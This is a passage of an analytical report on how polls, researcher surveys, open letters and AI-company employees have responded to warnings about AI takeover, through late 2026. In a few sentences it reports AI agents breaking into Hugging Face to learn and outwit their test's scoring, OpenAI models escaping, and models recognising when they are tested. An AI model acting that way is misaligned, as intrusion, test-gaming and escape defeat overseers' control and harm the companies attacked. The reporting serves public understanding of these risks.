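Polls from one fortnight in April 2023 show how much wording can affect the results. In its second poll, conducted between 7 and 11 April, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely extinction was as well as how concerned they were about it. On 14 April Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults about extinction within a set period.

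| What the pollster asked, April 2023 | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| At least somewhat likely that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 44% |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
| AI is the most likely cause of human extinction (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

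Public opinion can't have changed that much in two weeks. A campaigner could truthfully say that nearly half of Americans feared extinction by AI, and an industry lobbyist that fewer than one in ten expected it within a decade.

The word "concerned" is part of the trouble. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand could reasonably say she is very concerned, because the outcome would be so terrible, or not concerned, because it is so unlikely. YouGov can't tell whether her answer reflects how bad she thinks extinction would be or how likely she thinks it is.

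Naming a cause also raises the figure. In the second April 2023 poll, 43% of people were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, and then 46% were concerned about AI ending it. The figure was 66% for both nuclear weapons and world war. These answers are inconsistent as probabilities, because extinction by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific story more convincing than the general claim that includes it. Early in 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and a few months later 45% were concerned that AI would. This is inconsistent in the same way, since AI is a technology, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

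Poll results also depend on the answers offered. The Russian summary of Politico's poll lists only two answers below "moderate": a very small risk, chosen by 15%, and no risk, chosen by 7%. Someone who thought the risk was small, but not very small, had no obvious choice except "moderate", and would then have counted towards the 63%. The 37% who chose "significant" or "almost certain" are a better measure of how many people are seriously worried.

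When people can pick only a few dangers, fewer choose AI than several other threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. Democrats picked AI less often than Republicans (12% against 18%), the reverse of the later pattern. That may be because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

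Poll results on policy vary in the same way. Common Dreams reports that the polling firm Data for Progress described a bill to more than 1,300 likely voters in September 2026. The bill, which would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, got 68% support. That was twenty points more than a pause got in Politico's poll, which covered all adults and mentioned the benefits of continuing. The description of the bill or the restriction to likely voters may explain more of the gap than the mention of benefits. YouGov tested a similar change in 2023 by adding the critics' case to a question about a six-month pause, and support went from 61% to 60%.

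Americans also want contradictory things from AI development, so a developer could find support for almost any plan in their poll answers. In the CBS News poll, most people said the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but most also wanted development to slow down, though very few wanted to stop it. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% preferred staying ahead.

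None of the questions about extinction measures belief in a takeover. The best clue to what people think about gradually losing control is a list of worries in YouGov's spring 2026 poll. Some 57% were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" and another 23% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 80%, compared with 45% for the end of the human race. Some of them may have been thinking of a computer rejecting a mortgage application rather than humanity losing control of civilisation. Still, pollsters who ask only about extinction may be missing the version of the problem that most people find plausible.

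### Worried, but about other things

The clearest evidence on how much the issue matters to people, rather than whether they agree that AI is a risk, comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all respondents, 25% thought extinction was likely and didn't name AI as one of their top two issues.

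Subtracting the 25% from the 27% leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and also gave AI a high priority. The other 4% who gave AI a high priority didn't think extinction likely, so they presumably cared about something else, such as jobs or local data centres. These figures are rough because of rounding, but they suggest that most of the few voters who cared a lot about AI were not thinking about extinction.

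This may be partly irrational, but a voter could reasonably vote on rents if she thinks extinction is likely only in 300 years, or that no politician can do anything about it. Others may have said "likely" without really believing it, since people who think they will probably be killed usually do something about it, and very few of these voters seem to have done so.

Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls had shown that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular, but didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI salient. If they are right, warnings that come before the damage will always have trouble getting votes, and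 warnings about a sudden takeover will have the most trouble, because there may be little damage to see beforehand.

The poll came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it may already be out of date. By 20 September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. That is a large audience for a story about technology policy, although people tend to exaggerate how much news they follow. Hearing about the calls also doesn't mean people will vote based on them, and the poll didn't ask people to rank AI against other issues.

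Elections are a more demanding test of salience than polls, but they are difficult to interpret. Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Reuters reported that noise from data centres was angering neighbours and putting pressure on politicians. If a candidate won by opposing a data centre, the result would show that AI can decide votes, but those votes would be about noise and electricity bills. An election would be evidence that takeover had become salient only if the candidates agreed about the data centre and their differences over the control of advanced AI decided the result.

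### What happens when people hear a warning

A randomised experiment can isolate the effect of warnings on beliefs, whereas polls taken after a wave of warnings also reflect people's reactions to the break-in, their own use of chatbots and everything else in the news.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the largest such test, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with about 10,800 participants in total, they showed some people news headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk and others headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits, then asked about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more than extinction did.

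Warnings change what people say they believe, at least for a few minutes. One headline in an experiment is much less exposure than a month of news, but participants read it more attentively than they would most headlines, and they saw no rebuttal alongside it. The added concern may fade within days. The drop in YouGov's series after the spring of 2023 suggests that the effect of even heavy coverage can wear off.

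YouGov ran a smaller experiment on policy in April 2023, while testing its survey questions. It randomly assigned people to one of three wordings of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, and 61% when it mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". With about 330 people in each group, the four-point difference could easily be chance, so the one-sentence warning may have had a small effect or none.

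Surveys of an audience are much weaker evidence. A survey before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, for example, can record whether attendees changed their answers. But people who choose to attend such talks are probably more interested in the subject than most and more willing to be persuaded. A before-and-after survey also has no comparison group, and attendees may feel they ought to agree with a speaker after listening to him for an hour.

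Listeners also judge the motives of whoever gives the warning. In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought they were marketing their products as powerful. Repeated warnings from chief executives may not make the second group more worried, and each one may even lower their trust in the companies.

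### Does talk of takeover distract from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern or resources away from harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. It could be true of individuals or of institutions, and the evidence is much better for individuals.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment and the polls both count against the individual version. Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43% in YouGov's series, and the share of people very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. Worry about dependence on technology and worry about the loss of human creativity each rose five points. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, some of these figures should have fallen. People seem instead to worry about AI more or less as a whole, so a warning about one danger may, if anything, make them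 more likely to believe in the others.

This is limited evidence, because a survey respondent can be very concerned about every item on the list. Most critics are making a claim about money, staff and parliamentary time, which are finite.

Their case became prominent in the spring of 2023. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who study the harms of language models, replied to the March letter with two colleagues, writing that it was dangerous to let fantasies of an AI apocalypse distract people from what companies were already doing. In June a *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that such talk suited technology companies and hindered regulation of present harms. On this view, a chief executive would rather discuss superintelligence than a biased hiring program already in use, because regulating a system that doesn't exist costs the company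 nothing in the short term.

Erich Grunewald checked this against data at the end of 2023, in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. He looked at new policies, search interest in present harms, the Twitter followings of people who campaign against those harms, and the funding of organisations that work on them. He also considered whether concern about climate change had crowded out other environmental causes. He concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention or resources for present harms so far, though he considered no single piece of evidence conclusive. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination and fraud as well as catastrophic risks, which is evidence against the idea that governments can only attend to one of them.

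A weakness of Grunewald's check is that everything to do with AI was growing in 2023. Suppose an organisation that fights biased algorithms raised $2 million in 2022 and $3 million in 2023. Warnings about extinction could still have reduced its funding, because it might have raised $4 million if donors had never heard them. Testing this would require comparing funders or regulators that had similar budgets and interests but heard different amounts about existential risk. His data also stop before the much larger sums and louder warnings of 2026.

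In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and colleagues examine, premise by premise, the argument that attention to existential risk distracts from AI's present harms. For the argument to work, that attention has to use up something scarce, which would otherwise have gone to present harms rather than to an unrelated cause such as malaria. Present harms also have to deserve it more, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A philanthropist who gives to AI safety because he fears extinction might never have given money to fight biased algorithms, in which case his gift takes nothing from that cause. But when a regulator with twenty staff has two reports to write, time spent on one is unavailable for the other. Even if distraction occurs, the warnings could still be true, and if a takeover is at all likely, some distraction might be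 worth it.

News coverage offers little support for the critics' hypothesis, since only about 3% of articles on AI mentioned existential risk. The hypothesis is most plausible in small institutions with fixed budgets, such as a new government AI office or a university department with one post to fill, where hiring a specialist in takeover risk may mean not hiring one in discrimination.

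## How expert opinion has changed

In 2016, the median (middle) estimate among AI researchers was a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, such as by causing human extinction. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and months of warnings from famous scientists, the median was still 5%. On a similar question, the median rose from 5% to 10% by December 2024, but the average rose by only two percentage points.

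### Five surveys of AI researchers

Four of the five main surveys come from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her colleagues email people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2019 survey was a separate project that recruited from the same two conferences as the first survey. Most respondents build or study machine-learning systems and have no special skill at forecasting.

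In the older of their two main questions, Grace and her colleagues tell respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divide 100% among several possible effects on humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 they have also asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This second question covers misuse as well as takeover.

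The figures for 2016 and 2019 come mainly from *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the estimates for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts published the latest results only in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

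| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Extremely bad outcome: median (mean) | Extinction or disempowerment: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | – |
| 2019 | 296 | – | 2% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% (14%) | 5% (15.7%) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (9%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | – | 10% (18.3%) |

In January 2024 the headlines all said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The summary was imprecise, because respondents could have been thinking of a future in which humans survive but lose power.

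A third version of the question comes closest to takeover. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and her colleagues asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10% both times, and the mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. These answers are higher than those about AI advances in general. They should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but as a group the researchers made the same mistake as the Americans in YouGov's polls.

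The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of the first big wave of attention. The first ran in the summer before ChatGPT's release, and the second five months after the statement on extinction. Between the two, researchers' combined forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction barely changed, rising from 15.7% to 16.2%, but only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a real rise of three or four points.

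On the older question, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, but some researchers had become less worried, in the year when newspapers were printing more about AI and extinction than ever before.

### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of extinction or disempowerment: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 78%. The two in the middle both said 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%. I chose these numbers to match the 2023 results, but the real answers were spread similarly, with half falling within a range 19 points wide and a minority far above it.

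The median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks, though someone who considers all ten respondents equally likely to be right could reasonably use the mean. But the two people who said 40% and 78% account for almost three-quarters of the total, so the mean depends heavily on how many very worried people reply.

### Why the median stayed at 5% until 2023

Changes in wording can't explain it, because AI Impacts has kept its main questions almost identical. But the wording itself could explain why the figure is 5% rather than much lower. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question format. People gave far lower numbers after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. If many researchers say 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", they could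 keep giving the same answer despite a great deal of news.

Another possibility is that researchers who find the subject silly ignore the invitation, as a reader objected in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because extinction came up. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to reply out of alarm, and their median was also 5%.

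This defends the median well, but not the mean. About 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs. If their average answer was 50%, the 2023 mean would have been about 12% without them, instead of 16%.

New entrants to the field are harder to rule out as a reason the median held steady. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions. Turnover within the field matters more. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so about half had started since the 2016 survey. Researchers who were already in the field in 2016 could have grown more worried while less worried newcomers kept the median where it was. Testing this would require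 surveying the same people several years apart. The 2019 survey recontacted people from 2016, but that was three years before ChatGPT.

### The rise in December 2024

A median can jump even when few people change their minds, because most people answer in round numbers. If 48 of 100 researchers say 10% or more and the other 52 say 5% or less, the median is 5%. If three of them move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. Something like this probably happened between 2023 and 2024, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so differences in who replied could have affected the result more.

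The change in expert opinion was probably real but small. It is weak evidence that the warnings of 2023 worked, because it came more than a year later, after AI systems had improved a great deal. The date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task had also moved another five years earlier, to 2042.

The researchers' views on how fast AI should progress changed even less. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and Portfolio reports 34% for 2024. The share of all respondents who chose "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%, while the share who preferred faster progress fell from 38% to 34%.

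Most experts also worry more about other AI risks than about extinction. In December 2024, 83% of those surveyed thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. That study's response rate was 4%, but American voters show a similar gap between agreeing that the risk matters and making it a priority.

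The press often cites two other expert panels alongside these surveys, but those panels considered harms much milder than extinction, and their estimates don't imply that a takeover is possible. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a panel of more than 270 experts who saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050.

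### Do the worried experts know more?

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking about their views on AI risk and their familiarity with certain concepts from AI safety research. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the concepts.

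Field takes this as a reason to explain the basic ideas better. His survey can't show that learning the arguments makes experts worry, though such a finding would encourage people who issue warnings. An engineer may read about AI safety because a new model has already alarmed him. Someone who finds the first article unconvincing has little reason to read more, so he will stay both unfamiliar with the arguments and unconcerned. Friends and employers can also influence both familiarity and concern, since a researcher who joins a safety team will pick up its vocabulary and its opinions. And a test of vocabulary will miss people who know an argument under a different name.

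In 2023, Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. Finding the cause of this correlation would require teaching the arguments to a random half of a group of researchers and surveying everyone again some months later.

The experts in Field's survey fell roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people may not be able to control. Reading the arguments may not settle this disagreement, because many prominent sceptics already know them well.

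### The sceptics

Yann LeCun thinks people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He argues that humans want power over one another because they evolved as a social species, while a machine will have whatever goals and restraints its engineers build into it. He also thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world, the memory and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence requires. In his view, a dangerous system would need a design that nobody has invented yet, and he compares trying to make it safe now to trying to make jet engines safe in 1930.

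The usual reply to LeCun's first point is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system may seek power as a means to another goal, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. The break-in at Hugging Face is a small example. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators concluded that about 700 agents joined the attack mainly to find out how their test was scored and to outwit it. The agents had no apparent ambition to rule anyone. But breaking into one company is far short of taking control of a country, so LeCun could accept all this and still doubt that a takeover is possible.

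In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues considered how species have driven others to extinction, for example by competing for the same resources or destroying their habitat. They found no plausible way for AI to do this to humans on its own. AI systems depend on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. An AI that killed them would soon stop working, so they expect AI and humans to depend on each other.

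This is a good argument against sudden extinction in the near future. It gets weaker as robots do more of the work, and it applies much less to a takeover that people survive, because AI could rule people while still depending on them, as a government can with its farmers.

Many ordinary researchers share some of this scepticism. In 2023, 55% told AI Impacts that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Of eleven traits that the most advanced AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one the median respondent rated as less likely than not.

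### Letters and statements

Open letters show what some experts are willing to say in public, but not how common a view is, because nobody counts the people who read a letter and chose not to sign it.

Experts' public demands have grown much faster than their survey estimates of the risk. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. It didn't mention extinction, so a researcher who thought the idea absurd could have signed it. In March 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In May 2023 a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety named extinction as a risk but asked only that reducing it be a global priority. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on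 developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

One organisation wrote three of the four texts, so the differences between them partly reflect changes in its demands rather than growing alarm among AI researchers. The signatories also changed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed in 2025, but so did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, whose signatures are not evidence of what AI researchers think.

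Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contacted the first hundred signatories of the pause letter and asked why they had signed. Their paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023), reported a wide range of motives. Relatively few of the people who replied thought that AI was about to threaten humanity's existence, and many were more troubled by how fast companies were racing one another. Few expected the pause to happen. Newspapers had presented the letter largely as a warning about runaway AI, so readers could reasonably have thought that the signatories agreed about takeover risk much more than they did.

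### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. On 8 September he wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced the post two days later, when it had 24.1 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

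Several researchers gave numbers that autumn. Those below come from Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), NDTV, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

| Researcher | Chance of human extinction | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | Potentially within a decade |
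| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Not stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These estimates are not directly comparable. Williams's 70% applies only if nobody intervenes, so he could give a much lower figure for what will actually happen without contradicting himself. Reports can also change the period an estimate covers. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's period as the next decade, but the summary above it says "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

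Three of the five figures start at 10%, the same as the median in the December 2024 survey. Hubinger's figure is more alarming than the median because it covers only extinction, and only within ten years. Still, a reader who knew the survey had less reason to be shocked than most people who saw the headlines. The numbers became news when named people at the companies building AI systems stated them publicly, just after AI agents had broken into another company.

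A few researchers can draw attention to AI takeover risk without changing the typical estimate. Suppose five of the 1,580 researchers whose answers AI Impacts analysed in 2024 had raised their estimates from 10% to 50% and gone on television. The mean would have risen by about an eighth of a percentage point, and the median would not have changed.

The interviews that followed Coxon's resignation have the same limitation. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania wrote about the project. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, since members of safety teams are overrepresented. People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates of the risk than other researchers. In February 2026, 59 leading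 figures in that field gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

The surveys may miss the people with the most influence on developers' decisions. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Opinion at those companies could have changed a lot without affecting the survey's median.

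The survey's responses were also 21 months old when it was published, so they can't show how researchers reacted to events in the summer and autumn of 2026. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, and nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That is a little above the 34% who preferred slower progress in December 2024, but the questions differed, and with so few respondents the gap could easily be chance. In the same poll, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 49% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

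## Employees, recruits and resignations inside AI companies

Most AI researchers who answer surveys have no say in what the leading developers do. Worry about AI takeover probably affects those developers' decisions most directly through their employees, who can refuse a task, sign a petition, resign or join a competitor without first persuading the public. But the evidence that employees have changed those decisions is thin, and much of it comes from executives or anonymous employees.

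### Why companies listen to their staff

Few people know how to train the most capable models, and rival companies are eager to hire them. Employees also learn about risks first, and the public hears about them only when a company publishes them or an employee talks. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic made news in September 2026, had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he says models that recognise when someone is testing them are a routine part of the work.

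Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) write in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers can choose to work for organisations that share their values. They also mention Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer vision project. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Google's part in it, and the company then decided not to renew the contract.

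Staff can stop a project, as they did with Project Maven at Google, but Maven was easy to give up because Google could drop one contract and carry on with everything else. Employees worried about AI takeover want their company to be slower or more careful with its main product. That is a far bigger sacrifice, and competitors may not make it.

### From worry to action, and where it fails

An engineer who is convinced that the model she is helping to train could one day escape human control will act only if she also thinks that her own work adds to the danger and that objecting might help. Many engineers lack one or both of these beliefs. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which software engineers saw the consequences of their work as too remote to be their concern, or noticed a problem but lacked the power to fix it.

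If an employee objects, the company can listen and go ahead anyway. According to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*, OpenAI released a model in April 2025 after some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off", and later admitted that releasing it was the wrong call.

If an employee refuses a task, the company can give it to someone else. Students looking for jobs often told Abdalla and colleagues that turning down a job would be pointless because someone else would take it. They are right about most jobs. If two of a company's 500 product engineers leave, it can replace them within weeks. But if only five people at the company can fix a training run that has gone wrong, and two of them resign, the next model may be months late.

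Staff with scarce skills usually have the most to lose, because companies pay them partly in shares that they forfeit if they leave early. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares there, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* notes that most of the researchers who had left big AI companies over similar worries before him had stayed for years and cashed out first. Shares can therefore delay a warning by years even when they don't prevent it.

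Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they already owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that year, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the demand within days of journalists exposing it. This is an unusually clear case of publicity changing a developer's policy, though the policy was about employment contracts and OpenAI gave up very little by changing it.

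Resignations also change who is left. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers are very worried about takeover, and ten of them resign. The company replaces them with ten people who read about the resignations and applied anyway. Now only 10% of its researchers are very worried, and fewer people will argue for a delay when a test result looks alarming. The ten who left may do more good outside, for example by telling legislators what they know, but they have made the company less cautious.

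Worry about AI can be a reason to stay at an AI company. In the posts that NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology themselves. Evan Hubinger, who publicly agreed with him about the danger, kept his job at Anthropic. Further warnings are unlikely to make someone like Hubinger resign, because he already believes the danger is real.

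### Recruits who say why they turned a company down

Candidates may also influence companies they decide not to join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, Amodei (2026) describes a candidate with several offers who chooses Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. He then asks her to tell the companies she turned down why she chose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and calls the process a "Race to the Top".

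Amodei's claim is plausible. A company that loses five good researchers in a month will want to know why, and a new testing rule may be cheaper than outbidding Anthropic on pay. But he doesn't name a practice, a rival or a date, so nobody can check the claim. A company can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. Amodei has recruited thousands of people and knows what they told him, but he can't see how his competitors make their decisions. He also has a stake in the claim being true, since the Race to the Top is his main justification for building the technology he warns about.

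Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the idea of recruits telling the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, but he doubts that their reasons are reliable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that candidates have to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, so they may cite a reason to get the job. The company they turned down then gets a false impression of how much that reason matters to recruits. Amodei has also asked recruits to give these explanations, so a rival who has read his essay should take them less seriously than before.

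Insincere reasons for leaving could still influence a rival company for a while. If the company believes it is losing researchers because it lacks a certain policy, it may adopt that policy whether or not the belief is true. It might then find that it loses just as many people to Anthropic as before, and drop the policy.

Independent evidence on what recruits want is discouraging, but it doesn't cover the sought-after researchers on whom Amodei's mechanism depends. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Of six considerations, pay ranked highest, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns ranked lowest, at 5.01. The survey asked about military work, exploitative working conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health, but not about AI takeover. Many of the students were also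 desperate for any job, whereas a researcher with three offers at similar pay can choose the company she thinks is safest. The mechanism requires only a few people like her.

It is also hard to tell whether a rival copied a practice because of recruits, since companies read each other's announcements. When Amodei published his first call for more oversight, on 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours, according to an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan. That was too soon for recruits to have played a part. A fair test would compare how often rivals copied practices that recruits praised with how often they copied equally well-publicised practices that recruits ignored.

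### The employees' statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement asking the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026), and its website later listed 1,386 (Pacing the Frontier, 2026). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

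The signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to deliberately slow the most advanced AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they ask nothing of their own employers. They say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

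Many of the signatories were senior, including Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thinks the letter's careful wording explains much of its support. The signatories ask only for preparation, refer to "pacing" rather than a pause, and don't spell out how bad things could get. As with the earlier open letters, the number of signatures doesn't show how many people fear a takeover.

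Mowshowitz also reproduces a count of signatures as a share of each company's staff on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of the first day, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include signatures from the rest of Google. Anthropic's higher share fits Amodei's claim that people choose the company for its approach to safety, but its employees may also have felt safer signing after their chief executive had.

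The companies' responses did not commit them to anything. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI agreed that AI development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement", Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. Altman said in a podcast interview the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but he said he was reacting to the escape of his company's own models, so he might have said this even without the employees' statement.

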